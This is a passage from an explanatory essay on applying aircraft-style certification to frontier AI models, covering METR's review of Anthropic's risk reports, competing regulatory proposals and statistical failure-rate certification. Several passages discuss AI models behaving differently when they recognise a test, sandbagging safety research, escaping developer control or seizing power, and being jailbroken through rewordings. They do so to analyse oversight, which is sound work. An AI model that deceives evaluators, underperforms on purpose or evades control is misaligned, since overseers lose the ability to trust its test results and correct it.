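| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
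| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither |
| Research review and speed-up estimate, November | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

In November, Anthropic could still decline requests. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, but it acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

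### The threshold, and who decides

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and early in November it told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10 Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it had not based the decision on its observations of current models.

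A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so a dispute over whether the measured figure was 1.9 or 2.1 could not have settled the matter. It is also unclear how much METR's challenge contributed, because Anthropic warned investors after METR had finished its work inside the company but before METR published.

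When the FAA's specialists doubted the GE90 engine, they declined to approve the plan, and the new aircraft waited for about a year. METR, by contrast, can publish its doubts, but Anthropic can still use and sell the model. In October, METR needed the company's consent even to publish.

Anthropic also writes the rules that METR checks it against. The FAA fixes an aircraft's certification basis early, but Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports. The revision may have been an improvement, because METR had complained in its earlier review that the argument overlooked large speed-ups short of full automation. Still, being able to revise the threshold lets Anthropic decide how much its evidence has to prove.

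METR is weaker than the FAA because it lacks the power to refuse approval, not simply because the evidence is confidential. Boeing's safety assessments are not public either, and the published report on the 737 MAX leaves out the root causes of two design mistakes. But FAA engineers can read the confidential evidence and refuse the certificate. At Anthropic, METR could read much of the evidence but refuse nothing, and the officials who might act on it had only the redacted version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version.

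### Arguing that a system is safe

Critics object that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. The standard example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In his 2009 report, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved. The firm hired as independent adviser supported the result without reading the reports behind it.

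Nancy Leveson, who had reviewed the Darlington software, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She recommended that they try to show that it is *unsafe*, as they do in hazard analysis.

One way to handle objections is to make them part of the safety case. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2022) describes a method in which a reviewer attaches each doubt, called a defeater, to the step of the argument it could undermine. The developer then has to refute it, change the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. The FAA uses issue papers in a similar way for disputes about aircraft.

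This does not remove the bias, because somebody still has to think of the objections, but it makes them harder to forget and gives an outsider a definite job. For example, when METR complained about the miscounted survey answer, it named one step that Anthropic could correct. By contrast, Anthropic admits in the August report's list of limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, but the list does not resolve that doubt. The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it can hardly count as an independent critic of an argument about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

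### When the model can recognise a test

A reactor's shutdown computer gives the same output for the same readings, whether they come from the reactor or a tester. A language model, however, may find clues in its instructions that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If it acts differently when it finds such clues, a good test result shows only how it behaves in tests.

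For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and measured how well the models could tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may do better. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

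The 46,000 failure-free tests support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. But if a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 4,600 provide information about ordinary use, and they support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, none of them provide this information, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. The testers do not know what percentage the model actually recognises.

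Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". If so, it would weaken more than one of the four grounds for the company's third claim, just as a common cause can disable more than one engine. Tests of behaviour would be less valuable as evidence, and so would experience with earlier models to the extent that it came from similar tests.

A model might also vary its effort depending on how people describe a task, for example by doing worse work, without disclosing it, when researchers present the task as safety research. Anthropic considers a related danger it calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model spreads poor work over so many tasks that no single result looks suspicious. It claims that its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe.

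Testers have partial remedies. They can give a model the same task under several descriptions and compare the results, though this reveals only differences between the descriptions they thought to try. They can base tests on real work. They can also check samples of real work afterward, which avoids the problem of realism but may find the harm too late. Finally, they can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, as METR could with Mythos 5.1. A remark that the task looks like a test is useful evidence, but the absence of such a remark proves little, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.

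## Proposals to certify AI models the way aircraft are certified

METR could read Anthropic's private evidence but could not stop a release. Several proposals would give an outside body more power over frontier models, and some of their supporters cite the FAA as an example to follow. The proposals differ on who should examine a model, what the developer must prove, and whether anyone else can block its release.

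### A type certificate for a model

The most literal approach would copy the FAA's procedure almost step by step:

1. Before training a model that will need more than a set amount of computing power, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects at each stage, and its precautions against theft and accidents.
2. While the developer trains the model under supervision, the two sides write a certification basis. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
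3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating how the company may use it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

The first step goes further than the FAA does. An aircraft company can build a prototype before anyone has approved the design, because a prototype in a hangar endangers few people. But an AI model can do harm before release if someone steals it or its developer uses it internally.

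Type certification suits AI in some ways. Only a few companies train very large models, so a regulator would have few applications to examine, and applicants would have to disclose what they know. The main difficulty is the certification basis, the set of requirements a model must meet. Suppose one requirement reads "The model must not give a novice significant help in making a listed pathogen." The developer asks 100 novices to plan the work with the model and 100 to plan it without, and experts score the plans. The regulator can ask whether the novices tried hard enough, whether a trained biologist would have got more help from the model, and how large a difference counts as "significant". Aircraft engineers can look up an accepted method for most requirements, but nobody has agreed on a method for answering these questions.

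Enforcement would be difficult too. A company could use an uncertified model internally, and the regulator might not notice. The computing-power threshold would also become less reliable as developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

### Anthropic's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards, and that it should do so through an agency like the FAA. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required disclosure, because it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, and his main example is the threat to computer security from Claude Mythos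 Preview, an earlier Anthropic model.

The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal addresses four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

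Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review, including its opinion of the redactions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its criticisms, which is more freedom than METR had in its 2026 reviews.

Anthropic leaves legislators to choose how the government would stop a dangerous model. In the fullest version, an agency could act in any of four situations:

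- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

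Two optional limits would leave the agency much weaker than the FAA. One would require it to sue and persuade a court. The other would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under that second limit, the agency could do nothing if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, even if the agency's own experts disagreed. The FAA, by contrast, can overrule the people who make findings on its behalf.

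An airliner cannot enter service without a type certificate, but under Anthropic's proposal a company could release a model unless the agency stopped it. This is closer to how the United States regulates cars, where the regulator has to prove that a defect exists.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's proposal, would assign evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would need its evaluation before releasing their most capable models. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without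 penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the plan clause by clause in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. Suppose five companies each release a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and CAISI has one team that needs a month per evaluation. The team could evaluate 12, and under OpenAI's plan the companies could release the other 18 unevaluated. When the FAA is short of staff, by contrast, an aircraft's certification is delayed.

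OpenAI has a reasonable case for the deadline, since a new office could otherwise delay a useful model for months because it was short of staff. It also argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise and should not rely on one gatekeeper. Developers would face some pressure even without a veto, because they would have to explain publicly why they had rejected CAISI's advice, and federal agencies could not use a frontier model without a recognised evaluation. OpenAI would also keep companies liable for severe harm. Khan replies that liability is what would give the other duties consequences, yet OpenAI states it only as a principle.

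The two companies also differ over state laws, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. Khan warns that Congress can override a law faster than the government can build an evaluation office, so for some years the public might have the protection of neither. Anthropic's June proposal would leave state laws alone unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the strictest measures the proposal recommends.

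### Examiners for hire

Both companies would allow private examiners. OpenAI wants organisations certified by CAISI to assess developers periodically. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

Private examiners could start sooner than a new agency, but developers might pick the most lenient. Suppose that three firms each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. The chance of a wrong approval stays at 10% if the government assigns one firm at random, but rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if the developer can consult all three and hire the most favourable. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay them from a common fund.

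Khan questions whether a private market is worth building for roughly five companies, since a government team could be faster and more independent.

| Design | Who examines the model | What the examiner checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of FAA type certification | A regulator | Requirements written during training | The regulator, before training or before release |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | An independent evaluator, private or public | The developer's assessment of four dangers | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
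| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, by methods that CAISI must still develop | The developer |

### American practice in December 2026

Congress had adopted none of these designs by December 2026. On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for government review before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the voluntary review would last 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the clause ruling out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, but OpenAI preferred the civilian CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI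 diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

The government restricted access to two companies' models that same month. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI said only customers the administration approved could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, a limit the administration had requested.

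NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) described the directive to Anthropic as an export control order from the Commerce Department. It also reported that officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. OpenAI complied but objected that the restrictions kept useful tools from people who defend computer systems.

The American government could stop a release, at least temporarily, without any certification system. The companies lacked the protections an aircraft manufacturer has, such as published rules, a fixed certification basis and a known way to show compliance. When the standard is unknown, applicants cannot prepare evidence to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating competitors equally.

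The framework for the voluntary reviews was still confidential in September. Advocacy groups had urged Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and the organisation Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Some details of such reviews probably need to stay secret, since describing how a model helps hackers could itself help them, but that is a weak reason to withhold the procedure and the criteria.

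On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. The accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

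Trump called the tech firms' accord to police their own AI development "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability and regulation instead. The accord says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

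The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
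| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor can find that a company follows its own controls even if those controls are too weak, much as a program can pass every DO-178C check and still meet an unsafe requirement.

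A company can stop a release itself, as OpenAI did the day before the signing, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

### A machine without a specification

Certification depends on knowing what a machine should do. An engineer can specify what a sensor measures, how often, with how much error and in what conditions. Sceptics of the aviation model argue that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that invents and runs businesses on its own. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run the cloud computing business it later built, because that kind of business did not exist yet. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it could handle situations that nobody had described.

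One reply is that the specification only needs to prohibit certain actions, such as breaking the law. Sceptics answer that engineers don't understand models well enough to guarantee even this, and that adding more prohibitions wouldn't improve their understanding.

Others suggest starting with narrower tasks. Developers might show, for example, that a model resists a certain kind of attack in 99.99% of single responses. This would not make an AI-run company safe, but it would still be worth having. The sceptics accept that this is better than nothing, but they worry that conditions will change. A car that is 99.99% reliable at walking pace on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain at high speed. Companies can make a great deal of money from AI that works in new conditions, so they will use it in conditions that nobody could test safely.

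The sceptics also do not think that gradual progress will solve this. Engineers who built an instrument to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere could test it for heat and radiation beforehand, but it had to work the first time it got there. They understood the physics well enough to predict from the tests how it would perform in flight. An AI system might get its first real opportunity to seize power only after it is in use, and nobody has a comparable understanding of how it would then behave.

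This is a strong argument against certifying everything an autonomous AI might do, but a weaker one against a certificate limited to a few dangers, like the four in Anthropic's proposal. These resemble the failure conditions in an aircraft's hazard assessment, which engineers can assess without listing every state of the software. Help with a listed pathogen is specific enough for experts to recognise. "Loss of control" is much less specific, since it could happen in ways nobody has described, so a regulator who put it on the list would still face the original problem.

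The sceptics think that advanced AI needs the methods of high-reliability engineering but that nobody yet knows how to apply them.

### Expertise and influence

A regulator also needs people who can judge the evidence. The government has classified intelligence, specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers, but Khan notes that it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own experts. OpenAI proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary postings for industry researchers. It also wants CAISI to work out with developers how to measure AI's contribution to its own development. Khan sees this as a quick, convenient way to close the gap, but says the government could instead acquire the expertise itself.

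Cooperation risks letting the companies shape the rules they have to follow. Khan observes that when an agency keeps updating its standards, it is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here is the developer. Ordinary American rulemaking offers some protection because agencies have to publish proposed rules, take comments and give reasons. OpenAI's plan leaves out this process. The FAA also depends on applicants for expertise, but it normally invites public comment on its special conditions.

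Large companies might also gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches as it enters the top tier. In an invented example, compliance costs $20 million a year, which is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Anthropic's thresholds would spare most startups this cost, but a growing company would face all of it as soon as it crossed them. OpenAI's plan specifies neither a threshold nor who would pay.

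The industry has already influenced state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed to gain support, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

Basic terms also need definitions. OpenAI would require companies to report "critical safety incidents", but Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident after four years. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, offers a definition that includes any loss of control of a frontier model. Anthropic's proposal includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped its developer's control for a day and hurt nobody, the escape would meet the bill's definition but not this part of Anthropic's.

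### Choosing a failure rate

British officials derived aviation's failure limit of one in a billion from an accident record. Regulators have no such record for advanced AI and have not agreed how often a model may fail. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems in two stages. An authority first publishes an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. The developer then tests the system statistically and gets the certificate if the upper bound on its measured failure rate does not exceed the published rate.

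Certifying AI models the way aircraft are certified would make the authority decide openly how much risk the public should accept. Developers now make that decision when they choose their own thresholds. Outsiders could also repeat the certification test after every update without seeing inside the network.

Levy and Perl illustrate the idea with an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera. The authority allows one failure in a billion hours and divides this among the conditions that could confuse the network. With invented figures, the division might look like this:

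| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched lens | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Glare | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **1.0** |

A tool called RoMA tests the network by making many slightly altered copies of a picture that the network classified correctly. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set limit. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

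Levy and Perl give no measurements from a braking system, and their method could not realistically certify one to this limit. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, the formula that Balduzzi and colleagues applied to runway pictures. For an upper limit with 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion,

*e*^(−2*n*(10⁻⁹)²) = 0.01

which gives *n* ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. A simple count with no failures would need only 4.6 billion pictures, but they would have to be independent. The method is practical for much looser limits: a margin of 1 in 100 takes about 23,000 pictures.

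The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another weak point. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. In 1,000 altered copies, the highest score would probably be around 0.36, so the estimate depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. If one alteration in a million always fooled the network, the true failure rate would be 1,000 times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including such a case. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

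On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test with misspelled text, RoMA estimated that a language model's answer would hold up 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

The certificate would also leave out some important failures. RoMA starts from pictures that the network got right, so a brake that missed one pedestrian in 100 in ordinary pictures could still get an excellent score on the other 99. The result would not apply to conditions outside the range the authority chose, so the sceptics' objection about cold rain would still stand.

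Language models fit the method worst. Changing a few letters often produces scores that do not follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl also cite research in which trivial formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

Even a correct failure rate could mislead an authority about deliberate misuse, which RoMA does not try to measure. Suppose a model gives dangerous help for one in 10,000 random rewordings of a forbidden request. That rate may be acceptable if each user asks once, but somebody who used a program to try 10,000 independent rewordings would have a 63% chance of getting the help.
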